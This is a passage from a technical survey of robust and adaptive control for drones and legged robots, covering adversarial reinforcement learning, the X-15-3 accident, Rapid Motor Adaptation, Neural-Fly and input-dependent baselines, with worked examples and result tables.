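The controller's penalty is x² + u², and the adversary's is 2.0736 per unit of disturbance energy. The best controller has K = −5.50. Zhang and colleagues started at K = −4.6, which is stable without a disturbance because only 63 percent of the deviation remains after each step. They then kept the controller fixed and trained the adversary, which drove the system out of its stable region.

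The ratio from H-infinity control explains the failure. For K = −4.6, the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance energy is

(1 + 4.6²) × 0.15² / (1 − 0.63)² ≈ 3.64

The adversary can cause up to 3.64 units of cost for each unit of disturbance energy but is penalized only 2.07, so it always gains by increasing the disturbance, and its training problem has no finite solution. The same is true for the drone with a gain of 0.618 at any penalty below 3.618. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary's problem is well behaved if the controller is not only stable in calm conditions but also robustly stable, meaning that its worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance energy is below the penalty.

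Starting from a robustly stable controller doesn't make the scheme safe. From K = −6.6, where the ratio is 1.88, the adversary's training converged to w = 2.56x. When Zhang and colleagues then froze this adversary and trained the controller against it, the controller destabilized the system. Because the game is zero-sum, the adversary's penalty at every step, 2.0736 × (2.56x)² ≈ 13.6x², is subtracted from the controller's own penalty, (1 + K²)x². The result is negative once K is between −3.55 and 3.55. A larger deviation then lowers the controller's net penalty, so the optimizer weakens the correction until the deviation grows without bound.

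RARL limits the adversary's force and doesn't penalize the adversary for using it, so this exact loophole doesn't exist there. But a controller trained for a long time against one frozen opponent can still become very good at exploiting that opponent and useless against anything else.

Zhang and colleagues propose a double loop as a remedy. The inner loop trains the adversary to its best reply, and the outer loop then moves the controller by one small step. They prove that a controller that starts robustly stable stays so throughout training and converges to the optimum. For a starting controller that is stable but not robustly stable, they add a preliminary stage that lowers the worst-case ratio directly. Starting from K = −4.6, this stage made the controller robustly stable, after which even simple one-for-one alternation converged.

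Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to update the adversary many times for each controller update. Tessler and colleagues did the opposite in their probabilistic version, updating the controller ten times for each adversary update, and found that reversing this ratio hurt performance. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues start from a controller that can already withstand the adversary's strongest response, whereas a neural network usually starts from random weights. Tessler and colleagues also fixed the total number of training steps, so more updates for the adversary meant fewer for the controller. The double loop's guarantee applies only to linear systems, and there is no equally simple way to check that a neural network controlling a walking robot is robustly stable at the start of training.

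### Overfitting to one adversary, and too much caution

A controller can do well against the adversary it trained with and badly against another of the same strength. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested for this by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Controllers trained against a single adversary scored well against that adversary but extremely badly against adversaries from other runs. Controllers trained against three adversaries were generally robust to the swap.

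Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found a similar pattern in two simple competitive games. The larger the population of opponents during training, the longer a new adversary had to train before it could beat the controller. This training time matters most when someone is deliberately looking for a weakness. Wind doesn't learn, so for a drone it is only indirect evidence of robustness. The swap test is more relevant because it shows whether the controller has learned to handle a range of gusts or only one opponent's disturbances.

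Training against more adversaries does not stop a controller from being too cautious. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physical parameters to impossible values. The controller then performs worse in real conditions to do better in conditions that can't occur. The paper's method trains ten adversaries. In each round, it measures how much harm each one does, updates only the three most harmful, and trains the controller on its average result against those three. This is less pessimistic than preparing for the single worst adversary but more demanding than averaging over all ten.

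Dong and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each finished controller, with ten seeds. The returns below are normalized, so higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL, one adversary | Population of ten, sampled equally | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

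The method leads in every row, although its scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d have standard deviations above 0.2. Without a disturbance, it scored 0.95 on Hopper against 0.78 for ordinary training, and the two scored about the same on Walker2d, so the added robustness did not visibly reduce performance on either task. The lead also depends on the algorithm that updates the networks. When Dong and colleagues replaced TRPO, the algorithm used for this table, with PPO, another common choice, the single adversary did as well as their method on Hopper, scoring 0.88 against 0.87.

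The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Dong and colleagues state that the number of adversaries needed grows only in proportion to the desired accuracy. But their first theorem gives a minimum size for a sufficiently varied set of adversaries, which can't show that a small set is enough. Their second theorem concerns adversaries drawn at random. If one in a hundred is close enough to the worst, it takes 299 draws for a 95 percent chance of including one, and ten draws give less than a 10 percent chance. Dong and colleagues sensibly let their ten adversaries learn instead of drawing fixed ones, but neither theorem covers that case.

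Using ten adversaries also multiplies the computation, because every round needs simulated episodes against each of them before and after the adversaries' update. A builder with limited computing power could start with three, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, and use the swap test to check whether three are enough.

### Scoring the adversary by cost per unit of disturbance

Lee and Lee's method of 2026, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), returns to the ratio from H-infinity control. The controller minimizes and the adversary maximizes

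J = J₁ / J₂, with J₁ = E[ Σ γᵗ c(t) ] and J₂ = E[ Σ γᵗ ‖w(t)‖² ]

where c(t) is the cost of a step. Lee and Lee take the logarithm, which turns the adversary's gradient into

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

A harder push now helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the disturbance energy. The controller's gradient, ∇J₁/J₁, points in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training. On the one-line system, if the drone starts on target, doubling every push quadruples both the cost and the energy, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder and has to find a more harmful pattern of pushes. But if a harder push makes a machine fall over and incur a penalty, the cost can rise faster than the energy, and the adversary then gains by pushing harder.

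With the ratio as written, an adversary could make it arbitrarily large by barely pushing, because an episode that starts off target has a nonzero cost even in still air. Lee and Lee add 1 to the size of each denominator to keep the gradients from exploding, and this also removes the incentive to shrink the push to nothing.

They compared CoDRA with RARL, both action-robust versions, domain randomization and ordinary training, using 20 seeds for each. The tests took place in simulation, like those of Pinto, Tessler, Dong and their colleagues. On a double pendulum, two linked poles balanced on a cart, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every level of a constant sideways force:

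| Force on the upper pole (simulator units) | CoDRA: cost | CoDRA: episodes with a fall | RARL: cost | All five other methods: episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.63 | 8% | 5.13 | 54–100% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 78% | 8.01 | 87–100% |

The adversary's limit in training was 5, so the lead was large within the trained range and nearly disappeared just outside it.

When Lee and Lee changed the masses of the two poles, CoDRA performed best in eight of nine combinations. The exception was a light lower pole under a heavy upper one, where CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action-robust version. A drone picking up a heavy load on the end of a cable, or a robot lifting a box overhead, might resemble that exception more than the other eight combinations.

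Lee and Lee also trained a controller under random forces without an adversary. On the double pendulum, it did better than the five other methods in most conditions. At a force of 2, its cost was 2.54, against 0.62 for CoDRA, so the learned adversary clearly helped there. Averaged over the nine mass combinations, however, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Random forces are much simpler to implement, so they are worth trying first.

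CoDRA had no advantage on the single pole. Its cost without a disturbance was 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for ordinary training, and under the largest force it came third of six. Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most where an unregulated adversary would do the most damage. Part of CoDRA's lead on the double pendulum may also come from faster learning. Even without a disturbance, its cost there was about 30 times lower than that of ordinary training, which suggests that the ordinary controller had not mastered the task in its 100,000 training steps.

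Lee and Lee state that CoDRA's ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee. The ratio describes one controller facing one trained adversary, while the H-infinity norm covers every possible disturbance. In the one-line system, if an adversary trained against a controller with a gain of 0.618 ended up alternating its pushes, the measured ratio would be 0.724, but a steady wind with the same disturbance energy could cause five times as much cost.

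## Training a controller to adapt while it runs

An adaptive controller adjusts how it responds as conditions change, so it can be gentle in still air and forceful in a gale, whereas an adversarially trained network follows the same rule in both. Aerospace engineers built adaptive controllers long before anyone trained neural networks to control machines, and they learned that the adjustment can make a stable machine unstable.

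### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Near the top of a flight, the air is so thin that the control surfaces have almost no effect, while lower down a small deflection produces a large force. Any fixed gain is therefore too low for one part of the flight or too high for another. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, carried a controller, the MH-96, that set its own gains.

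Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* how the MH-96 adjusted its gain. It filtered its own output to isolate oscillations at the frequencies where instability would first appear, about 0.5 hertz in their reconstruction. It raised the gain when the size of these oscillations was below a threshold and lowered the gain when it was above. The design kept the gain close to the edge of instability because a high gain made the aircraft respond well throughout the flight. Pilots rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

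On 15 November 1967, one minute after launch, the motor drive of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the X-15's electrical system for almost three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe what happened next in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments came on, and the aircraft began to drift off its heading. Just past the peak of the flight, at about 80 kilometers, the pilot, Michael Adams, switched to manual control of the small steering thrusters but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 adaptive controller. The aircraft entered a spin and came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and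 Adams was killed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The controller's share of the blame is disputed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. But they list this as a contributing factor rather than a cause. The causes they name are the lack of environmental testing for the experiment, an aircraft design that gave Adams no warning that his controls and data might be unreliable, and ground control's failure to warn him. They think he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

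Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the simulated MH-96 lost control much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they conclude that it would have flown all of the program's roughly 200 flights safely. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. They had no flight recordings, they assumed the 80 percent loss, and their simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never came out of its spin. The NASA account is more convincing because it draws on telemetry from the flight.

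Work on adaptive flight control continued after the accident. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive system planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's design.

### A gain that keeps rising

An adaptive rule can destabilize a machine without any electrical fault. Suppose the drone of the one-line system starts with a gain of 0.5, and a rule raises the gain as long as the drone is off target:

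k(t+1) = k(t) + 0.01 x(t)²

If the motors act at once, the drone is stable for any gain between 0 and 2. Now suppose that they respond one step late and the designer has overlooked this, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1) + w(t)

The drone is then stable only for gains below 1. At gain k, a steady wind of 1 meter per step always leaves a drift of about 1/k meters, so the rule never stops raising the gain. Starting from a drift of 2 meters, the gain passes 1 after about 30 steps. The drone then swings back and forth roughly once every six steps. The swings grow, and the larger swings raise the gain even faster.

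Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the leading adaptive algorithms of their time had this weakness. Their counterexample is a system that looks simple to its designer:

y′ = −y + 2v

v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

Here y is the measured output, u is the command and v is the part of the command that has taken effect. The designer knows only the first equation and assumes v = u, which would make the rule u = −ky stable for every positive gain, so a high gain seems harmless. In the second equation, v lags u by about 0.13 seconds. With this lag, any gain above 17 makes the system oscillate with growing amplitude, about 2.6 times per second. Rohrs and colleagues found that commands at certain frequencies, or a small persistent disturbance in the measured output, could push the adaptive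 gains up until they passed such a limit.

The result caused years of argument because every real machine has delays that its model leaves out. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that even a slowly adapting system can become unstable, and that small neglected time constants can invalidate the condition behind earlier stability proofs. A simple precaution is to limit the adapted values. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves robustness for an algorithm that keeps these values inside a fixed region, but only for linear systems whose complete state can be measured. For the drone with late motors, a cap of 0.9 would be enough, but an engineer would have to know about the delay to choose it.

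### Estimating the disturbance instead of the gain

A disturbance observer leaves the gain alone and works out the disturbance from its effect. In the one-line system, the controller knows where the drone was, what correction it ordered and where the drone ended up, and the difference is the wind. Because position readings are noisy, the observer blends each new value with its previous estimate:

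ŵ(t+1) = (1 − α) ŵ(t) + α [x(t+1) − x(t) − u(t)]

The controller then subtracts ŵ from its next correction. With α = 1, it cancels a steady wind after one step, but a typical position error of 10 centimeters produces a typical error of 14 centimeters per step in the wind estimate. With α = 0.2, that error shrinks to about 2 centimeters per step, but the estimate takes 11 steps to cover 90 percent of a sudden change in the wind.

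L1 adaptive control and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) apply the same idea to real drones. An L1 controller runs a model of the drone alongside the real one, treats the mismatch as an unknown force and updates its estimate of that force very quickly. A low-pass filter smooths the estimate before it reaches the motors, which keeps the corrections away from the frequencies at which hidden delays cause trouble. INDI compares the measured acceleration with the one the last command should have produced and changes the next command by the difference. O'Connell and colleagues explain that both methods can adapt quickly without a higher feedback gain, so the main limits become delay, sensor noise and the controller's update rate. They cite an INDI racing drone that kept its typical position error to 6.6 centimeters at speeds of up to 12.9 meters per second, but needed 500 control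 updates per second and optical sensors on its motors.

These methods estimate a force at the drone's center, which summarizes the effect of wind well. Ice poses a different problem for a walking robot because it changes the effect of every command. The robot's controller has to identify the current conditions and adjust how the robot walks to suit them.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues developed for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, learns both in simulation, in two stages.

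The simulator knows the true conditions, so in the first stage the controller can use them. Seventeen numbers describe them: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the individual motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. A small network μ, the encoder, compresses these 17 numbers (e) into eight (z), which the researchers call the extrinsics. The controller π, which they call the base policy, receives the extrinsics together with 30 measurements of the robot's state x and its own previous command:

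z = μ(e)

a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z)

The controller outputs a target angle for each of the robot's twelve joints. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. Because only the reward shapes μ, the extrinsics need to retain only what changes how the robot should walk, and don't have to distinguish between conditions that call for the same commands.

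A real robot has no access to e, so in the second stage the team trains another network, the adaptation module φ, to estimate the extrinsics z from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second of walking. The training is supervised, since z is known in simulation, and minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the module's estimate.

Kumar and colleagues collect the data for this stage by letting the robot walk with the module's estimates of the extrinsics, which are random at first, and pairing each stretch of walking with the true extrinsics. If the robot walked with the true extrinsics, it would walk well, and the data would not include the stumbling that the module's errors cause. This stage takes three hours.

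On the real robot, φ produces a new estimate ten times per second, while π issues 100 commands per second using the latest one. Both networks' weights stay fixed. The controller adapts only through changes in eight input numbers, so no gain can grow without limit, as one does in the Rohrs counterexample. But there is no proof that the feedback loop, in which the estimate and the robot's movement affect each other, is stable.

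### What RMA achieved

Kumar and colleagues tested three separately trained versions of each controller in simulation, with 1,000 episodes per version. The conditions changed at random about once per second, compared with once every 2.5 seconds in training. Motor strength also varied over a slightly wider range, from 88 to 122 percent of normal instead of 90 to 110 percent.

| Controller | Success | Distance covered |
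|---|---|---|
| Base policy with the true extrinsics | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Domain randomization | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Direct estimate of the physical parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Base policy without adaptation | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Extrinsics tuned by trial walks | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

RMA failed in 26.5 percent of episodes, and the controller given the true extrinsics failed in 23.8 percent, so a perfect estimator would have prevented only about a tenth of RMA's failures. The rest came from limits of the controller or the robot, or from situations in which no controller could have succeeded.

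The base policy without adaptation did worse than domain randomization. A controller that has learned to depend on the extrinsics is more vulnerable without a good estimate of them than one trained without them. RMA's 11-percentage-point lead over domain randomization comes from one robot in one simulator, and researchers were still comparing the two methods on quadrotors in 2026.

The team threw a 5-kilogram bag onto the real robot's back while it walked. The body dipped, the estimated extrinsics jumped, and the robot pushed harder with its legs and recovered its height. It also carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate, although the training payloads went no higher than 6 kilograms. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of runs. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell under heavy loads but mostly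 failed to move forward.

The robot had more trouble with stairs and rubble, having never trained on stairs and having no camera. It succeeded in 80 percent of trials when stepping down 15 centimeters or crossing a pile of cement or pebbles, and in 70 percent when walking down the steps of a hiking trail. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes fell at sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once, and they recommend adding vision. No improvement to the estimator would fix this, because half a second of history contains no information about a step the robot has not reached.

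The indoor results are averages over only five trials per task. Even if all five trials succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55 percent.

### Retraining on imperfect estimates

A two-legged robot has less time than a four-legged one to recover from a wrong estimate. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, applied RMA to Cassie, a life-sized pair of robotic legs. They described the conditions with 147 numbers, again compressed them into eight, and gave the module about two seconds of history. The module's estimates remained inaccurate because the robot's movements do not reveal everything in the extrinsics. The base policy had trained on the true values, so it performed much worse with the estimates.

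Their solution, A-RMA, adds a third stage. They freeze the adaptation module and continue training the base policy with the module's estimates as input. The policy can then learn how much to rely on the estimates and which errors are likely. The table shows the results in simulation, where each episode lasted at most 20 seconds. Jerk measures how abruptly the joints move.

| Controller | Average time before a fall | Jerk |
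|---|---|---|
| Extrinsics estimated once, then frozen | 7.1 s | 0.64 |
| RMA | 11.4 s | 0.92 |
| A-RMA | 14.0 s | 0.30 |
| Controller with access to the true conditions | 14.2 s | 0.28 |

The third stage recovered almost all the time that RMA had lost to poor estimates, and the robot moved far more smoothly. Its error in following speed commands was about the same, at 0.30 compared with RMA's 0.29. Each of these averages comes from only ten episodes.

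In a second, more detailed simulator, the team compared A-RMA with a domain-randomized controller. Both followed all 147 tested combinations of forward and sideways speed, but A-RMA's speed error was 2 percent lower forward and 17 percent lower sideways. A-RMA also stayed upright at a friction coefficient of 0.2, while the other controller needed 0.3, the lowest value in training. Ordinary RMA also stayed upright at 0.2 but drifted sideways. The real Cassie towed a wheeled load of about 40 kilograms, crossed a wet plastic sheet and walked over foam and wooden planks. The team ran the towing and foam tests only twice each, too few times to show how reliably the robot can do them.

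### Neural-Fly: a learned model with a few adjustable numbers

For a drone in wind, it is possible to prove more. Neural-Fly, the controller that O'Connell and colleagues published in 2022, combines a neural network with classical adaptive control. It approximates the unknown aerodynamic force f as a product:

f ≈ φ(x) · a(w)

The network φ (unrelated to RMA's adaptation module) depends on the drone's state x, which consists of its velocity, tilt and rotor commands, while the coefficients a depend only on the wind w.

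A simplified drag law shows the advantage of this split. Suppose the force is c(w − v), where v is the drone's velocity, w is the wind's velocity and c is a constant. This equals 1 · cw + v · (−c), so the basis functions are 1 and v, and the coefficients are cw and −c. When the drone reverses from 2 meters per second forward to 2 backward, the force changes by 4c, and a disturbance observer has to catch up. The basis function v accounts for the change at once, and the coefficients stay the same as long as the wind does.

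Real aerodynamics are too complicated for such a formula, so the team learned φ from flight data. They flew a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 meters per second. That gave 12 minutes of flight and 36,000 data points. Training looks for one network that fits all six winds, with separate coefficients a_k for each wind k:

min over φ, a₁, …, a₆: Σ ‖y − φ(x) a_k‖²

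where y is the measured force. However, a drone leans into the wind, so its tilt reveals the wind speed. The network could memorize which tilt belongs to which wind and would then be wrong in any new wind. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to guess the wind from φ's output, and penalized φ whenever the guess was good. This is an adversary too, but it acts on the training data and never pushes the drone. The whole training takes five minutes on a desktop computer.

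In flight φ stays fixed, and the controller updates only twelve coefficients, four for each direction of the force. The update rule is

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The term −λâ slowly pulls the estimated coefficients toward zero, which keeps them from drifting when the flight data contain little information about them. The middle term corrects them when the predicted force φâ differs from the measured force y. The last term corrects them when the drone is off its path, as measured by s, which combines position and velocity errors. R reflects how noisy the force measurement is, and P sets the size of the corrections and adjusts automatically. One complete cycle takes 10 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer.

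O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.5-meter-wide figure eight in front of a wall of 1,296 fans and measured the average distance from the intended path. In the last column, the wind rises and falls between 6.1 and 10.9 meters per second.

| Average error (cm) | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
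| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's update rule without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, including winds twice as strong as any in its training data. Without the network, its update rule did about as well as INDI, so most of the improvement comes from the learned basis. The basis also transfers well between drones. When it was trained on data from a drone that weighs little more than half as much, Neural-Fly still had the second-lowest error in every wind.

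The team reports an average improvement of 35 percent over INDI, but in the strongest wind, 12.1 meters per second, the error was only 14 percent lower. The gusts in the varying wind were also easy to handle. They took about three seconds to rise from the lowest to the highest speed and repeated every 6.28 seconds, the time for one lap, so each gust hit the drone at the same point of the figure eight. Outdoors, in a breeze of up to 4.9 meters per second, the error was 7.5 centimeters with satellite positioning.

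### What the stability proof covers

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

with each quantity at its largest value over the flight. Here d is the part of the force that the learned basis can't represent, ε is the error in measuring the force, a is the set of ideal coefficients for the current wind and da/dt is how fast they change. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the drone, the network and the controller's settings.

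The proof assumes that the drone obeys the standard equations of motion, that the intended path has bounded derivatives and that the measurement error is bounded. Many older results in adaptive control also require the flight to keep exciting every basis function, but this proof does not. Removing that requirement matters in practice because a drone that has to make extra movements to learn about the wind can't also fly precisely.

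The result guarantees stability, but a builder can't use it to calculate a safe distance, because it gives no numerical values for the constants and d can be measured only in winds that the team has flown in. In a new kind of wind, the error still converges to some limit, but nobody knows that limit in advance. Even with a perfect basis and perfect sensors, the term λ‖a‖ leaves some error in a steady wind. If a gust arrives as an instantaneous jump, da/dt is infinite, which makes the bound infinite too.

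The equations also assume that the drone produces whatever force the controller orders. On the real drone, a separate controller first has to tilt the aircraft, and the rotors have a maximum thrust. O'Connell and colleagues acknowledge that flight near these limits needs further research. The X-15-3 had reached a similar limit when it broke up, with its control surfaces moving at their maximum speed.

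### Why updating the whole network is slower

Neural-Fly's training is a form of meta-learning, which prepares a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning, was published by Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine in 2017. It looks for starting weights θ from which one or a few gradient steps on new data lead to good performance:

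θ′ = θ − β∇L(θ, new data)

where L is the error on the task and β is the step size. Training chooses θ so that θ′, and not θ itself, does well across the training tasks.

This can adapt a controller to conditions that no small set of coefficients describes, but the robot first has to collect the new data. Kumar and colleagues note that robots adapted this way needed several real trial runs. The method at the bottom of their RMA table, which tunes the extrinsics rather than the weights by trial, used 40,000 control steps, or almost seven minutes of walking. In a test where conditions changed every second, its result was out of date long before it was ready. A robot that could not yet walk on rough ground would also keep falling while it collected data there.

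O'Connell and colleagues add that a small onboard computer can't update an entire network as often as a drone needs commands, and that the updated network could produce unpredictable outputs and destabilize the drone. Gradient-based adaptation is better suited to changes that last for days, such as a new gripper or a worn joint, when engineers can collect the data in a safe place and test the new weights before using them.

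### When adaptation makes things worse

An estimate that arrives too late can do more harm than none. Suppose a disturbance rises and falls regularly, and the controller cancels it with a perfect estimate that is T seconds old. If the disturbance has a period P, the fraction that remains is

2 |sin(πT/P)|

The correction amplifies a gust whenever the gust's period is between 1.2 and 6 times the delay. With a delay of half a second, this affects gusts that repeat every 0.6 to 3 seconds, and the correction doubles those that repeat every second. O'Connell and colleagues measured a delay of up to 30 milliseconds for computation and communication on their drone. If that were the only delay, gusts would have to repeat more than about five times per second before the correction made them worse. A low-pass filter limits the amplification by making the estimate respond less to fast changes, but the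 correction then also cancels less of the slower ones.

Conditions outside the training range are harder to recognize. Controllers don't always fail there: a robot using RMA carried twice the largest payload used in training, and a drone using Neural-Fly flew in wind twice as strong as any in training. But RMA's adaptation module outputs eight numbers for any history it receives, including one from a staircase or a broken leg, and those numbers don't indicate whether the history resembles the training data. A broken sensor causes a similar problem, since the module may respond to false measurements as if the floor had changed. Builders therefore need a separate check, such as comparing the robot's next movement with the one predicted from the estimated conditions.

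Finally, every adaptive controller's estimate is wrong for a time at the start and after each change. A tenth of a second after a robot steps onto ice, 80 percent of RMA's half-second history still describes the dry floor. At its top training speed of 0.35 meters per second, the four-legged robot travels less than 18 centimeters before the old data are gone, and it has four feet to help it recover. Cassie's history lasts about two seconds, during which the robot walks about 2 meters at its highest commanded speed of 1 meter per second. The base policy has to keep Cassie upright over that distance, so builders should test the policy with deliberately wrong estimates as well as good ones.

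## Acting on disturbances that can be measured

An adaptive controller detects a gust from the motion the gust causes, so its correction always comes late. A sensor that measures the wind directly lets the controller act before the drone has moved. Recording the wind also makes training less noisy, even for a controller that will fly without a sensor. The input-driven approach includes both uses of wind measurements.

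### Feedforward control

Feedback control corrects a deviation after it appears, whereas feedforward control measures the disturbance, predicts its effect and cancels that effect in advance. For example, a heating system with feedforward control starts the boiler when the outdoor temperature falls instead of waiting for the room to cool.

In the one-line system, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the feedback rule u = −x removes all past drift but leaves the newest gust. If a reading m(t) of the wind arrives before the command, the controller can order u(t) = −x(t) − m(t). Then

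x(t+1) = w(t) − m(t)

and the only drift left is the measurement error. A sensor that reads 10 percent low leaves a tenth of each gust. A sensor that is one step late leaves w(t) − w(t−1). In a steady wind that is nothing, but if the wind alternates between pushes of +1 and −1 meter, the drone drifts 2 meters, twice as far as it would without the sensor.

An exogenous wind doesn't depend on the drone's position, so acting on a wind measurement creates no new feedback loop. Feedforward therefore can't make a stable linear system unstable, whereas raising the feedback gain can. Feedforward needs a model, because a real drone has to convert the wind speed into a force and the force into rotor commands. Engineers usually combine feedforward with feedback, which corrects for sensor and model errors. A learned controller can learn the conversion during training if the wind measurement is one of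 its inputs.

FlowDrone, the quadrotor with hot-wire wind sensors, is a physical example. With a delay of up to 25 milliseconds, it can reduce the effect of regular gusts whose period is longer than 0.15 seconds. An estimator that lags by half a second can do this only for periods longer than 3 seconds. When the wind is falling, the filter on FlowDrone's readings raises its limit to as much as 0.75 seconds. The rotors' response time raises these limits further.

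### The input-driven Markov decision process

Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, extend the Markov decision process to disturbances of this kind. They add an input z(t), such as the wind force or the next job to arrive, with its own transition rule:

P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t), z(t))

P(z(t+1) | z(0), …, z(t))

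The reward may also depend on z. The input affects the state, but it is exogenous because neither the state nor the action appears in the rule for the input.

If the controller observes the current input z, and z is a Markov process, then z and the system state s together form a complete state and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The problem is only partially observed when the controller doesn't observe the input, as with unmeasured wind on a drone. In that case the input may follow any process.

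Whatever sensors it has, a controller can act only on inputs up to the present moment. But once a training episode is over, the training program can use the whole recorded input sequence, including the inputs that came after each action, to judge whether that action was good. The finished machine needs no sensor for this, because the recording is used only to calculate the weight updates.

### Judging an action by the conditions that followed

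The usual baseline, the average return from a state, makes a good command look bad if a storm follows it. Mao and colleagues replace the average with an input-dependent baseline, b(ω, z), where ω is what the controller observed and z is the input from that step to the end of the episode. In practice, this baseline is the expected return from ω under that input. Training then compares each return with what the controller normally achieves in the same storm.

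A baseline that knows the future might seem to distort the gradient. It changes the average gradient by

E[ ∇ log π(a | ω) · b(ω, z) ]

and a short calculation shows that this term is zero. The controller did not know the future input when it acted, and the action has no influence on that input, so given ω the two are independent:

P(a, z | ω) = π(a | ω) · P(z | ω)

For any fixed ω and z, the average over actions is therefore

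b(ω, z) · Σ π(a | ω) ∇ log π(a | ω) = b(ω, z) · Σ ∇π(a | ω) = b(ω, z) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

The factorization step in the proof requires the input to be exogenous, meaning that the controller's actions don't affect it. Suppose a self-driving car either edges into a lane or waits, each with probability one half, and the driver behind brakes if and only if the car edges in. Edging in earns 1 point, the braking subtracts 10, and waiting scores 0. Training should discourage edging in, which scores −9 in total. But a baseline that depends on whether the driver braked equals −9 when the car edges in and 0 when it waits. The return minus the baseline is zero for both actions, so the controller learns nothing, however many episodes it trains on.

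### How much noise the baseline removes

Mao and colleagues calculate the benefit for a walker on a line of grid cells. At each step the walker chooses a = +1 or −1, an exogenous input adds z = +1 or −1 at random, and the reward is a + z. The best choice is always +1. At the start of training, the controller picks either action with equal probability. The ordinary baseline is then zero everywhere, so every lucky or unlucky push stays in the gradient estimate. The input-dependent baseline subtracts the pushes and reduces the variance of the estimate by

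Var(a) · Var(z) / (4(1 − γ²)²)

With both variances equal to 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 1/(4 × 0.19²) ≈ 6.9. The remaining variance, which comes from the randomness of the walker's own later actions, is γ²/(4(1 − γ²)²) ≈ 5.6. The total falls from 12.5 to 5.6, so training needs fewer than half as many episodes for an equally precise gradient. If the pushes were ten times as large, the variance would fall from about 698 to the same 5.6, a factor of 124. The method is therefore most useful when the disturbance, rather than the controller's choices, causes most of the variation in the score.

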